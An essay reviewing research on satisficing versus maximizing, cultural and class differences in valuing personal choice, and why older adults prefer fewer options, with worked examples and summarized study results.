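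One such strategy is Simon's adapting threshold. Suppose Ben starts at 0.95 and lowers his threshold by 0.05 after every phone that falls short, without going back to earlier ones. If each phone he examines takes 0.02 off his final score, he will on average examine about 5.3 phones and end up with 0.76, close to the optimal 0.80. He does this without using the odds or the size of the deduction.

But he was lucky in his choice of rule. If each look cost 0.0002, the same rule would have him lower his standards much too fast, leaving him with only 0.87 when 0.98 was possible. How well a rule of thumb works depends on the setting. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others call a strategy ecologically rational to the extent that it suits its setting, which they judge by results such as profit or accurate prediction.

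Used-car dealers seem to have found a rule that suits their market. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all the dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at regular intervals until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors waited less time before cutting the price, which makes sense because a car that has gone unsold for a month in a busy market is probably too expensive. This pattern suggests that the dealers had adapted to local conditions, but it doesn't show that their rule was the most profitable one.

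A simple rule can also be more accurate than a complicated one, even if the complicated one takes no extra effort to use. A complicated rule requires estimating many quantities from past data, so it may fit accidents in the data rather than lasting patterns. In one comparison, the standard method for calculating the best mix of 25 investments would have needed about 250 years of market data to beat splitting the money equally among them. Harry Markowitz, who invented the method, used an equal split for his own retirement savings.

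This is good evidence for simplicity but not for satisficing, because an equal split involves no search and no threshold. Some marketing managers use a rule that is closer to satisficing. To predict whether customers will return, they count a customer as lost if he has bought nothing for a set number of days. In data from three industries, this rule predicted later purchases at least as well as an elaborate statistical model.

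Artinger and colleagues note limits to such results. In a comparison across 63 data sets, simple rules did well when there was little data to learn from, but lost their advantage as the data grew. Most tests have also been about predictions, which have a right answer, rather than personal preferences. And few models of satisficing under uncertainty specify how people first set their thresholds. Simon and Gigerenzer give good reasons to reject the assumption that optimizing is always the rational procedure, but it does not follow that any particular threshold is sensible.

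Another advantage of thresholds is that Ben could set one for each feature without deciding how many hours of battery life a better camera was worth. If he has no settled answer to that question, there may be no single score for him to maximize. People seem to shop this way even for trivial things. When researchers tracked people's eyes as they chose between brands of instant noodles, a model with separate thresholds predicted their choices much better than one that added up the features.

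### How people decide when to stop

Researchers cannot easily tell from an ordinary purchase whether the buyer satisficed, because the buyer might like that product best. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by using options with objective values. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options, with no time limit, and received the value of their choices in two randomly selected rounds.

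In this first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the most valuable option 38% of the time, at an average cost of $3.12 a round. The researchers also recorded which options students selected along the way, and used this to estimate the amount at which they stopped looking:

| Length of each sum | Options | Missed the best | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 operations | 10 | 7% | $10.05 |
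| | 20 | 22% | $11.73 |
| | 40 | 29% | $16.38 |
| 7 operations | 10 | 24% | $8.41 |
| | 20 | 56% | $8.39 |
| | 40 | 65% | $10.39 |

A second experiment, with 76 students, was designed to show how people search. The computer picked a random moment and paid out whatever the student had selected then, so students had reason to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. Most moved from worse options to better ones, as people do when they work through a list one item at a time. They tended to keep looking when the best sum so far was below a certain amount and to stop when it was above it. This rule matched about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue with the short sums and 78% with the long ones, compared with 50% for someone who stopped at random.

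The students were therefore satisficing, but not quite optimally. They sensibly accepted less when the sums were harder, because each option took more effort to check. But they also held out for more when the list was longer. The optimal threshold does not depend on the number of options, since checking one more takes the same effort and has the same expected benefit whether 5 or 35 remain.

The options were worth about $4 on average, but most were worth less and a few went up to $35. If students had been using the optimal rule, their thresholds for the short sums would imply that looking at an option cost them about 32 cents on the list of 10 and about 6 cents on the list of 40, even though the sums were equally hard on both lists. This supports the earlier suspicion that Ben might be fussier with 50 phones than with five.

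Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a longer list is a reason to search longer to learn what is available. But in the lab they already knew how the values were distributed. In the second experiment, the students also did not lower their thresholds over time, although later selections were less and less likely to count. Both results fit Simon's account better than the economists' version, in which people adjust the threshold to each situation.

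Other evidence also points to a mixture. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements while they chose under time pressure. They were good at picking the best item they had seen, and their decisions to stop searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Experts satisfice too. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, examined hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced chess players and found that a satisficing model predicted how complexity affected their choices, while models based on maximization did not.

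None of these studies separated people who score high on the Maximization Scale from people who score low. They suggest that nearly everyone uses thresholds, as Simon thought.

### Choosing what can survive a surprise

In a search, a person can tell what an option is worth once she has examined it, but she may examine a college or a job thoroughly and still badly misjudge it. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision* that the rational approach to such choices is "robust satisficing" rather than maximizing expected value. Robust satisficing means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that will deliver it over the widest range of surprises.

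Suppose Ana has job offers from a bank and a library. She expects to rate the bank at 90 out of 100, but every unpleasant surprise, such as a bad manager or a cancelled bonus, would take off 15 points. She expects to rate the library at 75, and each surprise there would take off only 5.

| | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's best estimate | 90 | 75 |
| Surprises it can absorb if she needs at least 60 | 2 | 3 |
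| Surprises it can absorb if she needs at least 75 | 1 | 0 |

If 60 is good enough for Ana, as a robust satisficer she takes the library job, even though the bank job has the higher estimate. If she needs 75, she takes the bank job. Robust satisficing differs from minimax, the rule of choosing whatever would be least bad if the worst happened. If the worst is five surprises, the bank job would fall to 15 and the library job to 50, so under minimax she would take the library job however much she needs.

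Schwartz and colleagues present settling for good enough as a standard even for ideal reasoners. Simon had stressed the limits of the mind, while they stress the limits of what anyone can know. However long she thinks, a 17-year-old can't work out whether she will get along with her roommate or still love biology in two years. In their retirement example, a saver could look for the investments that will produce a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, rather than those with the highest expected return.

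The main difficulty is whether robust satisficing avoids relying on probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2021), in *Tough enough*, discuss the worry that it seems plausible only because people tacitly assume some. The library job is the more robust choice because it would take three surprises to make it disappoint Ana, and only two for the bank job. But if libraries are closing all over the country and the bank is very stable, three surprises at the library may be more likely than two at the bank, so the library job may be more likely to disappoint her.

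Schwartz and colleagues reply that robustness measures only how far things can change before the outcome stops being acceptable, which requires no assumption about how likely those changes are. That is true of the calculation, but it does not explain why Ana should care about the result. They also say that under certain conditions, a more robust choice is more likely to lead to a satisfactory outcome, and the method is most convincing under those conditions. It gives Ana a reasonable way to choose when she has no idea which surprises are more likely, but if she has some idea, she should use it.

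Robust satisficing would not necessarily save her any time. She would still be maximizing how much can go wrong while still leaving her with a good enough job, and to do that properly she would have to compare every job on offer. Robust satisficing justifies her choice of an option with a lower expected value, but not Ben's decision to buy the third phone he sees.

### Turning down something better

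All these arguments recommend settling for good enough as a response to some obstacle, such as the time and effort of searching or the limits of knowledge. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) claims that settling can be rational even without such an obstacle. On his view, someone can reasonably choose a lesser option while knowing they could have a better one without giving anything up.

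One of Slote's examples is an afternoon snack. You have had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. There is a free candy bar in the refrigerator beside your desk, and you know you would enjoy it. You are not on a diet, worried about dinner or too busy, but you leave it there because you are fine as you are. In another example, a fairy-tale character gets one wish and asks for enough money to be comfortable for life, though he admits he would be better off with more. Slote thinks few of us would call either choice irrational.

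David Schmidtz's work suggests one way to resist such examples. People often settle for less in one part of life to do better overall. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of an essay collection on the subject, describes Kate, who declines a friend's chocolates after a good meal. She seems to be giving up some enjoyment for nothing, but she may be watching her weight or wanting to get back to work. If so, she is satisficing locally to optimize globally. Slote agrees that such motives are common but denies that they must always be present, just as one can accept that people are often selfish but deny that every kind act is selfish underneath.

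Philip Pettit agrees with Slote that the man with the wish has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough. But Pettit argues that the man's choice is irrational because he has no reason to choose moderate wealth over great wealth.

Slote's first answer is that people can rationally choose between two equally good options without any reason to prefer one. This is true but doesn't help much, because the man with the wish believes his options are not equally good. Slote's better answer is that a moderate person does have a reason not to wish for great wealth, since it is far more than he needs. This reason will not persuade a maximizer, but Slote thinks reasons can depend on a person's own concerns.

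"More than I need" is certainly a reason not to go to any trouble for extra money, but it is less clearly a reason to refuse the money when it is free. Slote comes close to conceding this in a footnote about a man who is selling his house and thinks $80,000 is a good price. Slote defends him for accepting a firm bid of $80,000 at once, even if he could safely wait a few days for a better one. But if the man has firm bids of both $80,000 and $90,000, Slote says nothing need stop him from taking the $90,000. Slote adds that in real life the seller can never be sure he won't need the extra $10,000.

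So even on Slote's view, the claim applies mainly where the stakes are trivial, as with the snack, or where the person is guaranteed never to need more, as in a fairy tale. Whether it applies also depends on what well-being is. If the candy bar would give you pleasure, a hedonist has to count leaving it as a small loss. On a desire theory, you may have lost nothing, because you didn't want it, in which case you haven't turned down anything better.

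Slote's critics do allow ordinary satisficing. The philosopher Tucker describes a consensus, citing Pettit, Schmidtz and Michael Byron among others, that someone who does not know all of his options can appropriately choose the best he knows of, provided it is good enough. Ben's choice is therefore appropriate even though he never looked at 47 of the phones. It would be harder to justify if the shop assistant showed him a better phone at the same price and he still bought the first one.

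Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two standards for "enough", a fixed level of good and a reasonable share of the possible improvement. Suppose the fixed level is 60 out of 100 and a reasonable share is 80%. Someone at 20 who could reach at most 50 must get to 50 on the first view but only to 44 on the second. Someone at 80 who could reach 100 need do nothing on the first view but must get to 96 on the second. Slote's examples of contented people depend on the fixed level. That version of satisficing is easygoing only for people who already have enough, and it requires those who are badly off to do as well as they can.

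### A rule, a habit and not trying very hard

People call three different things satisficing, and the arguments above do not support them equally.

Satisficing, as a decision rule, means setting a standard and searching until an option meets it. The stopping calculation and Simon's adapting threshold both support this rule, but following it can take a lot of work. If the first ten phones fall short, a person following the rule either examines an eleventh or has a reason to lower the standard.

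Satisficing by habit means stopping at good enough without considering whether this particular choice deserves more effort. The habit saves people from working out how to approach each choice, but it can serve them poorly when the stakes or the difficulty of searching changes. If Ben keeps his threshold of 0.8 when each look lowers his payoff by only 0.0002, he ends up with 0.90 instead of a possible 0.98. That difference hardly matters for a phone, but it might for a first job, where maximizers started on higher salaries.

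Low effort means taking the first phone. If each look subtracts 0.02 from the total value, Ben is left with 0.48 on average by doing this, less than the 0.55 Ana gets by examining 20 phones. Taking the first phone is the right policy only if each look subtracts at least 0.5, half the difference in value between the worst phone and the best.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso cite the Pittsburgh research on decision outcomes as evidence that satisficers may often make objectively better decisions. But a low score on the Maximization Scale could indicate any of the three, so the result is not evidence for thresholds in particular. Researchers could tell the three apart by showing people a run of poor options and seeing which low scorers keep looking.

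## Does choosing for oneself matter more in some cultures and classes?

Choosing for oneself seems to matter more to middle-class white Americans than to working-class Americans, Asian American children or students in Mumbai, at least when the choice is a pen or a puzzle. But many of the studies are small and more than 15 years old, and psychologists disagree about what they mean. Some conclude that autonomy is a Western value. Others reply that everyone needs autonomy but can have it even when someone else chooses.

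The arguments about when to stop searching assumed that Ben picks his own phone. In many families and workplaces somebody else would pick it, and Ben might not mind.

### When mothers or classmates choose

Decades of American research had found that people are more motivated when they have a choice, even a trivial or illusory one. Iyengar and Lepper (1999) suspected that this depends on culture. They drew on the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, who argued that Westerners tend to see themselves as independent individuals, while East Asians tend to see themselves as part of a web of relationships. People who see themselves as part of such a web might be glad to do what someone close to them has chosen.

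*What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) describes the two experiments that tested this idea. In one, European American and Asian American children aged seven to nine worked on one of six activities. Some children picked the activity themselves, while others had it picked by an adult they had never met or by their mothers. European American children were most motivated when they picked the activity themselves, and were less motivated when anyone else did. Asian American children were most motivated, and performed best, when their mothers picked it.

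In the other experiment, fifth-graders played a computer game that taught mathematics. The choices had nothing to do with the mathematics, such as which icon to use as a game piece. The two groups differed in which condition left them most motivated and taught them most:

| Who chose | European American children | Asian American children |
|---|---|---|
| The child | Best | Second |
| Classmates | Worse | Best |
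| Younger children at a rival school | Worse | Worst |

Children who had no choice got the same icons that other children had picked for themselves, and no icon made the sums easier. The differences must therefore come from what it meant to the children to choose, or to have someone else choose for them, and not from choosers getting something better, which Scanlon calls the instrumental value of choice.

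It is less clear why the rival school's choices put off the Asian American children. The children there were rivals, but they were also strangers, younger and lower in status, and any one of these differences might explain the reaction.

### Liking one pen and taking another

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, asked whether people choose what they like. They compared students at prestigious colleges in Mumbai with students in northern California. Both groups were used to shopping, and in a pilot study they valued choice in everyday purchases about equally.

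The Indian students had preferences as definite as the Americans'. When 90 Indians and 88 Americans rated pictures of 72 products, both groups took about 1.7 seconds per product. When they rated the same pictures again, the Indians repeated 60% of their ratings and the Americans 63%. But when students had to pick one product out of four, the Indians took 4.3 seconds on average and the Americans 3.8.

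To check that the Indians were not just slower at comparing pictures, Savani and colleagues timed 59 more Indian students. The students took 3.8 seconds to pick a pair of shoes for themselves and 2.7 seconds to spot the pair without laces. This is a weak check, because finding missing laces is probably easier for anyone than choosing shoes, and no Americans did the task.

The better evidence compares what students liked with what they took. Sixty Indians and 49 Americans tried five pens, rated them and then chose one to keep. The Americans took their top-rated pen 84% of the time and the Indians 62% of the time. With so few people, the true gap could be from about 6 to 38 percentage points. In a follow-up, 67% of another 102 Indian students took their favourite, and Savani and colleagues found no sign that the others were politely avoiding the most expensive pen. Someone choosing at random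 would take the favourite 20% of the time, so the Indian students' choices did follow their preferences, but less closely than the Americans' choices did.

Savani and colleagues then tested how students reacted to losing a choice. Each student picked a pen. The experimenter let some students keep theirs, but took the pen back from others, explaining that it was the last of its kind, and gave them a different one. Among 68 Americans, those who kept their pen liked it considerably more than the others liked the replacement. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random American who kept her pen would have rated it higher than a random American rated a replacement about 76% of the time. Among 97 Indians, the two groups' ratings did not reliably differ.

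By mistake, the Americans had rated their pens from 1 to 7 and the Indians from 1 to 4, so the researchers had to rescale the answers. But they found the same pattern in a milder experiment, in which both groups used the same scale and the experimenter simply picked a pen for some of the students. The 59 Americans liked a pen more if they had picked it themselves, while the 47 Indians liked the pens they picked and the pens they were given equally. In both experiments, this difference between the two countries was statistically significant.

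Savani and colleagues concluded that Americans are more motivated than Indians to express their preferences by choosing. Part of the effect could instead come from how well the pens suited the students. Students who did not get their choice usually received the pen that the previous student had picked, so the pens were about equally good in both conditions, but a student who picks her own pen can pick one that suits her. If Indians follow their preferences less closely, choosing would do less to get them a pen they like. The researchers cite an argument that a choice made after a few seconds of looking is practically random, but that seems too strong, since a few seconds is long enough to see which design one prefers.

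### Seeing an action as a choice

Indians and Americans may also differ in what they regard as a choice. In *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010), Savani, Markus and three colleagues reported five studies in which Americans were more likely than Indians to see actions as choices. This held for both trivial and important actions, and for people's own actions as well as those of others. Indians were more likely to see an action as a choice if it involved responding to another person.

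Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three:

- **Mixed (2018).** Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated one of the studies as part of a large project on how well findings hold up across samples and settings. After they controlled for how important people thought each choice was, they did not find that Indians saw more choice in actions involving other people.
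- **Successful (2019).** Safin and colleagues had participants click to register choices. In a sample of about 450, Indians clicked less often than Americans, but not in a control condition. The averages were almost identical to the original ones.
- **Failed (2023).** Boyce and colleagues counted a student replication as a complete failure in their review of 11 years of such projects.

FORRT also lists two attempts to recalculate the results from the original data. One came close to the published figure it checked, and the other reproduced two of five claims.

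There is reasonable evidence that Americans see more choices around them than Indians do. The evidence that Indians see more choice in dealing with other people is much weaker.

Thinking about choice may also make people feel more independent, in Asia as well as in America. *The salience of choice fuels independence* (2021) reports four studies with 1,288 people in the United States, Singapore and India. Singaporean students who recalled choices they had made, rather than things they had done, represented themselves as larger than their peers and were quicker to recognise words about independence. This suggests that the difference between cultures lies partly in how often everyday life prompts people to think in terms of choice.

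### Class differences within one country

The pattern in the Californian experiments may be typical of middle-class Americans rather than Americans in general. Savani and colleagues describe research by Snibbe and Markus (2005) in which middle-class European Americans liked a pen more if they had chosen it, but working-class European Americans did not. The working-class participants also did not rank CDs any higher after choosing them. Hernandez and Iyengar describe a similar contrast between countries, in which North Americans liked a CD more after choosing it over an equally attractive one, but Japanese participants did not.

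In *Choice as an Act of Meaning*, Stephens, Markus and Townsend (2007) studied what people want a choice to express. Working-class Americans were more likely than middle-class Americans to take a pen that looked like the others on offer. They also liked their own pen more when somebody else had picked a similar one, and reacted more positively to the idea of a friend buying the same car. For them, choosing the same thing could express a connection with other people. In Scanlon's terms, choice had demonstrative value for both classes, but they wanted to demonstrate different things.

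These results count against the idea that Westerners value choice and others do not. The students in Mumbai came from middle- and upper-class families and responded to an assigned pen much as working-class Americans did. Savani and colleagues limited their conclusions to everyday purchases by people in similar circumstances, rather than extending them to all Indians or all Americans.

Differences between countries can also shrink. Kim and Markus (1999) found that European Americans tended to take a pen in the less common colour and East Asians the more common colour. A later test of the same idea, with 729 people, found a much weaker difference (*r* = 0.12, compared with 0.52 originally), and more of the Chinese participants took the uncommon colour than in 1999. Some people also belong to more than one culture. Hernandez and Iyengar describe an experiment in which people familiar with both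 Chinese and American culture explained events differently depending on which culture's symbols they had just seen. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to how much a person wants to choose.

### Choosing and being autonomous

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone needs autonomy, whatever their culture. The experiments on children and pens seem to count against the theory. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) describe the rival view that autonomy benefits only people in Western societies, because pursuing it conflicts with the value other societies place on relationships.

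Defenders of the theory reply that the critics have confused autonomy with choice. Chirkov and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a person "fully accepts, endorses, or stands behind" what she does. Suppose Ana's sister, who knows a lot about phones, picks one for her. If Ana approves of this and is happy to use the phone, she can be autonomous without having chosen it. If Ben's employer lets him choose between two phones he dislikes, he has a choice but may not feel autonomous.

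Deci and Ryan argued in 2000 that people can internalize someone else's wishes, or adopt them as their own, and that a close relationship makes this easier. On this account, the Asian American children were motivated by their mothers' choices because they accepted those choices as their own, so they remained autonomous even though they had not chosen for themselves.

Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this account in Hong Kong. Their first study involved 56 children, about 11 years old on average, who were taking optional after-school courses. Thirty-three had picked the course themselves, and the other 23 said their mothers had picked it. The children rated how willing they were to attend and how much they liked the course, and answered questions about how warm or rejecting their mothers were.

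The effect of choosing depended on how close children felt to their mothers. The published figures imply that among children who felt fairly distant (one standard deviation below average closeness), those who had picked the course were about 0.8 points more motivated on a six-point scale than those who had not. Among children who felt close (one standard deviation above average), those who had picked it were about 0.2 points less motivated, a difference not reliably different from zero.

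Bao and Lam recognised that mothers who are close to their children might know what they like and pick the same course the child would have. They therefore had 58 children solve word puzzles that the children had either chosen themselves or believed their mothers had chosen. The puzzles were matched between the two conditions, so a mother's knowledge of her child could not affect them. A third study, with 48 children, did much the same with teachers. In both studies, having a choice again mattered less to children who felt close to the adult.

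The experiment with mothers is weaker than it appears, because Bao and Lam assigned whole classes rather than individual children, with only one class in each condition. Anything else that differed between the two classes, such as the mood that day, could have affected the results.

In the fourth study, with 99 children, Bao and Lam examined autonomy instead of choice. Autonomy was linked to motivation no matter how close the children felt to their teacher. Self-determination theory predicts this result if autonomy and choice are different things.

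### Which results separate the two views

Iyengar and Lepper's account and self-determination theory can both explain why Asian American children were motivated by their mothers' choices. In the first, the children wanted to fit in with people close to them. In the second, they had made their mothers' wishes their own. The finding would favour one view only if the other predicted a different result.

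In the fourth Hong Kong study, Chinese children who felt more autonomous were more motivated. This favours self-determination theory, because the result would not be expected if autonomy benefited only Westerners. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) summarise other supporting evidence, including a link between individual autonomy and well-being among Singaporeans, Chinese Canadians and other Canadians.

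Autonomy, defined as endorsement, is close to motivation, because a child who fully accepts a task is almost by definition willing to do it. If researchers infer acceptance from how hard the child works, no result could count against the theory. They need to measure acceptance separately, preferably before the work begins.

The European American children's results are harder for self-determination theory to explain. Most of these children were presumably close to their mothers, which should have helped them accept their mothers' choices too. Yet those choices motivated them less than their own did. Deci and Ryan can reply that cultures differ in how people express autonomy, and that an American child may see a mother's choice as interference where an Asian American child sees help. This is plausible, but they would then have to accept that taking a choice away does more harm in some cultures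 than in others.

The Mumbai students had no close relationship with the experimenter, yet they liked the pen he gave them as much as one they had picked. Neither a wish to please loved ones nor trust in the person choosing explains this very well. The students may not have cared much about pens. They may also have seen the experimenter as a peer, since he dressed and acted like a fellow student, and 79% of participants in an earlier, similar study rated him as their equal.

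The most direct challenge to self-determination theory comes from Tripathi (2018), who studied corporate professionals in India and the United States. Instructions designed to support autonomy increased the Americans' motivation and reduced the Indians'. The difference was so large that the two groups hardly overlapped. In a second study, Indians were far more likely than Americans to prefer a message appealing to workers' obligations over one appealing to personal choice.

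This is strong evidence against telling managers everywhere to stress personal choice, but weaker evidence against the claim that people everywhere need to endorse what they do. An Indian employee who believes in her obligations could meet them autonomously, in Chirkov's sense, and might find talk of personal choice irrelevant. To test the theory, researchers would have to find out whether she endorsed the work.

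The dispute matters less for Ana and her sister than it might seem, because under both views a choice made by someone a person trusts can be as good for her as her own, but a stranger's choice may not be. The Hong Kong results suggest that taking choices away from people just because their culture values close relationships would be a mistake, since some of them are not close to the person who would choose for them.

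### Maximizers in China

Culture may also affect how much maximizing lowers people's well-being. In *The tyranny of choice*, Roets, Schwartz and Guan (2012) gave the Maximization Scale and the Regret Scale to adults in the United States, in Belgium and the Netherlands, and in China. They combined five questionnaires on happiness, life satisfaction, stress and mental health into one measure of well-being. The coefficients below are adjusted for sex, age, income and education, and can be read much like correlations.

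| | United States | Western Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 307 | 263 | 218 |
| Maximizing and regret | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Regret and well-being | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| Maximizing and well-being | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.11 |

Maximizers were about equally prone to regret in all three places. But in China, regret was only weakly linked to well-being, and maximizing was not reliably linked to it. Roets and colleagues suggest that where people believe happiness comes from making the right choices, a choice they regret feels like a personal failure, but where this belief is weaker, people can regret a purchase without thinking less of themselves.

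This explanation fits the figures, but Roets and colleagues did not measure how much people valued choice or how many options they had. A difference in either, or in something else about the societies, could explain the result. The samples also differed in recruitment, age and education. The Americans belonged to an online research panel and were 41 years old on average, while the Europeans and Chinese came from students' social networks and were in their early thirties. About 90% of the Chinese participants had some higher education, compared with 70% of the Europeans.

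Maximizing may do some harm in China too. When Roets and colleagues analysed the parts of the scale separately, Chinese people who found decisions difficult had lower well-being, though the link was less than half as strong as in the West. The overall correlation of −0.11 and the stronger one that Peng and colleagues found among Chinese students both fit a true correlation of about −0.2, so China may differ from the West only in degree.

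Within the West, high standards went with lower well-being in Western Europe (−0.22) but not in the United States (0.01). Roets and colleagues had also measured a positive form of perfectionism, setting oneself demanding goals. It went with slightly higher well-being among the Americans (*r* = 0.14) and slightly lower well-being among the Europeans (−0.13), which may help explain why the two regions differed on high standards.

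Roets and colleagues say maximizers may be better off in China than in the West. But they found the highest well-being among Western satisficers, so their results don't support giving everyone fewer options. Having too few options can also be a problem. In *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations* (2022), Reutskaja, Cheek and colleagues surveyed people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, and found that people outside the United States more often felt they had too few options than too many.

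### How satisfied people want to be

People do not all want the highest possible well-being, although comparisons across countries usually treat a higher score as better. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness maximization is a WEIRD way of living*, reanalysed two large studies that had asked people in 61 countries what level of life satisfaction would be ideal. People in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic) societies tended to aim for the maximum, which was less common elsewhere.

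Krys and colleagues suggest that the ideal took hold in north-western Europe because the mild climate made survival easier. This explanation is speculative, since comparing present-day countries cannot show why a value arose centuries ago, but the finding about ideals does not depend on it.

If Ana rates her life 7 out of 10 and thinks 10 would be ideal, her life falls short of her own standard. Someone else who gives the same rating may think 7 is about right. A life-satisfaction theorist who cares whether people's lives meet their own standards should treat the two answers differently, even though a questionnaire scores them the same. The stress and mental health questions that Roets and colleagues used have less of this problem, because few people regard sleeplessness or constant strain as part of an ideal life.

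## Why do older adults prefer fewer options?

Older adults say they want about half as many options as students do. Lower confidence and declining mental abilities probably explain some of the difference, but it could also be a difference between generations. The evidence doesn't show that older people choose better from a short list than from a long one.

Everyone ages, whereas people mostly keep their culture and class for life. If ageing itself changes how much choice people want, a set of options that suited someone at 25 may not suit them at 78.

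### How many options people ask for

A change to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, prompted much of this research. In 2006 the programme began to cover prescription drugs through competing private plans. People had an average of 42 plans to choose from that year and 55 the next.

In *Older Adults Prefer Less Choice Than Young Adults*, Reed, Mikels and Simon (2008) asked 99 Cornell University students and 102 people aged 60 to 94 at senior centres in New York City how many options they would like in six kinds of decision. They also asked which of seven set sizes, from 2 to 26 options, would leave people most satisfied, and averaged the two answers.

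| Decision | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 19.5 | 6.0 |
| Apartments | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Doctors | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Jams | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Drug plans | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Hospitals | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| All six | 9.8 | 4.8 |

Students' answers about cars varied widely, and some very high ones raised their overall average. Without the car answers, the averages were about 7.9 for students and 4.7 for older adults. The difference remained reliable when the researchers left out extreme answers.

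The question did not specify whether a larger set would contain better or cheaper options. A student who assumes that 20 car models mean more competition and lower prices is asking for cheaper cars as well as more models. Older people may not make that assumption.

Mikels, Reed and Simon (2009), in *Older Adults Place Lower Value on Choice Relative to Young Adults*, asked people what they would pay for a wider choice of drug coverage. The 53 younger adults, averaging about 20 years old, valued larger sets progressively more. The 53 older adults, averaging about 75, valued the extra options less, although they were much more likely to need the coverage.

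Both studies compared only young and old adults. In 2013, Reed, Mikels and Löckenhoff studied people aged 18 to 90. According to The Team W's *100 More Things #184*, a short summary for designers, the number of options people wanted fell steadily with age across a variety of decisions.

### Do older people maximize less?

In *Choosing to be happy?*, the psychologists Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Strough analysed two surveys of 2,221 American adults aged 18 to 91. The participants filled in the Maximization Scale in 2010, and in 2012 they reported how they had felt the day before.

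Older people maximized less, with a correlation of −0.20 between age and the total score. The difference was mostly in alternative search. With the other parts of the scale held constant, age had a correlation of −0.28 with search, −0.06 with decision difficulty and −0.02 with high standards. So older people's standards seem to be about as high as younger people's, but they are less inclined to keep looking.

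The wording of the questions may account for some of the age difference. A retired man who has been married for 50 years will probably disagree with the search items about better jobs and trying out relationships, even if he shops thoroughly for a car. But older people scored lower on all six search items, with correlations from −0.07 to −0.29, so these two items cannot explain the whole difference.

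Results from smaller studies are mixed on whether older people maximize less. *Aging and choice* (Tanius, Wood and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of −0.26 between age and maximizing among 192 people in the Los Angeles area, while the Pittsburgh study of decision outcomes found no reliable link.

In the national surveys, older people also reported fewer bad feelings, and their lower maximizing scores accounted for part of the difference. When Bruine de Bruin and colleagues controlled for maximizing, the coefficient linking age to bad feelings shrank from −0.13 to −0.09. They suggest that older people may be choosing in ways that keep them happy. But they measured feelings only in 2012, so they could not tell whether people felt better after they began to search less or whether people who were already contented saw less reason to search.

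Wanting fewer options and maximizing less may also be separate changes. In *Choosing with confidence*, Reed, Mikels and Löckenhoff (2012) gave students the short form of the Maximization Scale in two studies, and the scores did not predict how many options the students wanted in either one. This is weak evidence, because the short form was unreliable in the first study and the second study was small.

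### Five explanations and what they predict

The best-known explanation comes from psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory. According to the theory, people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left. People who expect a long future seek knowledge that may be useful later, while those who expect less time give priority to how they feel now. A long search for the best option means effort and worry now for a benefit later, so it should appeal less to people as they age.

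The other explanations concern what people can do, what they think they can do, what they have learned and when they were born.

| Explanation | Why older people would want fewer options | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Socioemotional selectivity | They care more about feeling good now | Young people who feel they have little time left will also want fewer |
| Cognitive decline | Comparing many options takes them more effort | Extra options will do more harm to older people's decisions |
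| Confidence | They feel less able to choose well | Anyone who loses confidence will want fewer |
| Experience | They already know what they like | The age gap will be widest for things older people know best |
| Cohort | They grew up with fewer options | They will have wanted fewer at 20 as well |

More than one of these explanations could be right. For example, confidence may fall because ability does, and people who find choosing harder also find it more unpleasant, which gives them more reason to avoid it.

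### Which predictions hold up?

The confidence explanation has the most direct experimental support. In their 2012 experiment, Reed and colleagues had students choose a photo printer, which one student would receive. The students first filled in questionnaires. The researchers then falsely told some of them that their answers showed they would find the decision easy, and told others they would find it difficult. They told a third group nothing.

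The 54 students in the analysis could ask for between 4 and 20 printers to choose from. Those who expected a difficult decision asked for 8.2 on average, compared with 13.8 in each of the other two groups. The researchers had told students that the smaller sets were random selections from the larger ones, so they had no reason to think a small set would contain better printers. Because the students were randomly assigned to groups, the loss of confidence probably caused the difference.

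This explains the age gap only if older people are less confident, and no older people took part. *Age Differences in Social Decision-Making Preferences and Perceived Ability* (2023) supplies some of the missing evidence, because older people tended to think their ability to make decisions had got worse. But their preference for making decisions with others mostly fell with age, although one might expect it to rise in people who doubt themselves.

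The evidence that cognitive decline explains this preference is mixed. Liu, Wood and Hanoch report in *Choice and Aging* that differences in cognitive ability help to explain why older people prefer fewer options. But in *Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults*, Badham and Hamilton varied how much information people saw about politicians, foods and medicines, and found similar age differences for simple and complex choices. The 2008 survey does not fit the explanation well either. Drug plans are harder to compare than jams, so cognitive decline would be expected to produce a larger age gap for drug plans, but students wanted 1.6 times as many jams as older people and only 1.5 times as many drug plans.

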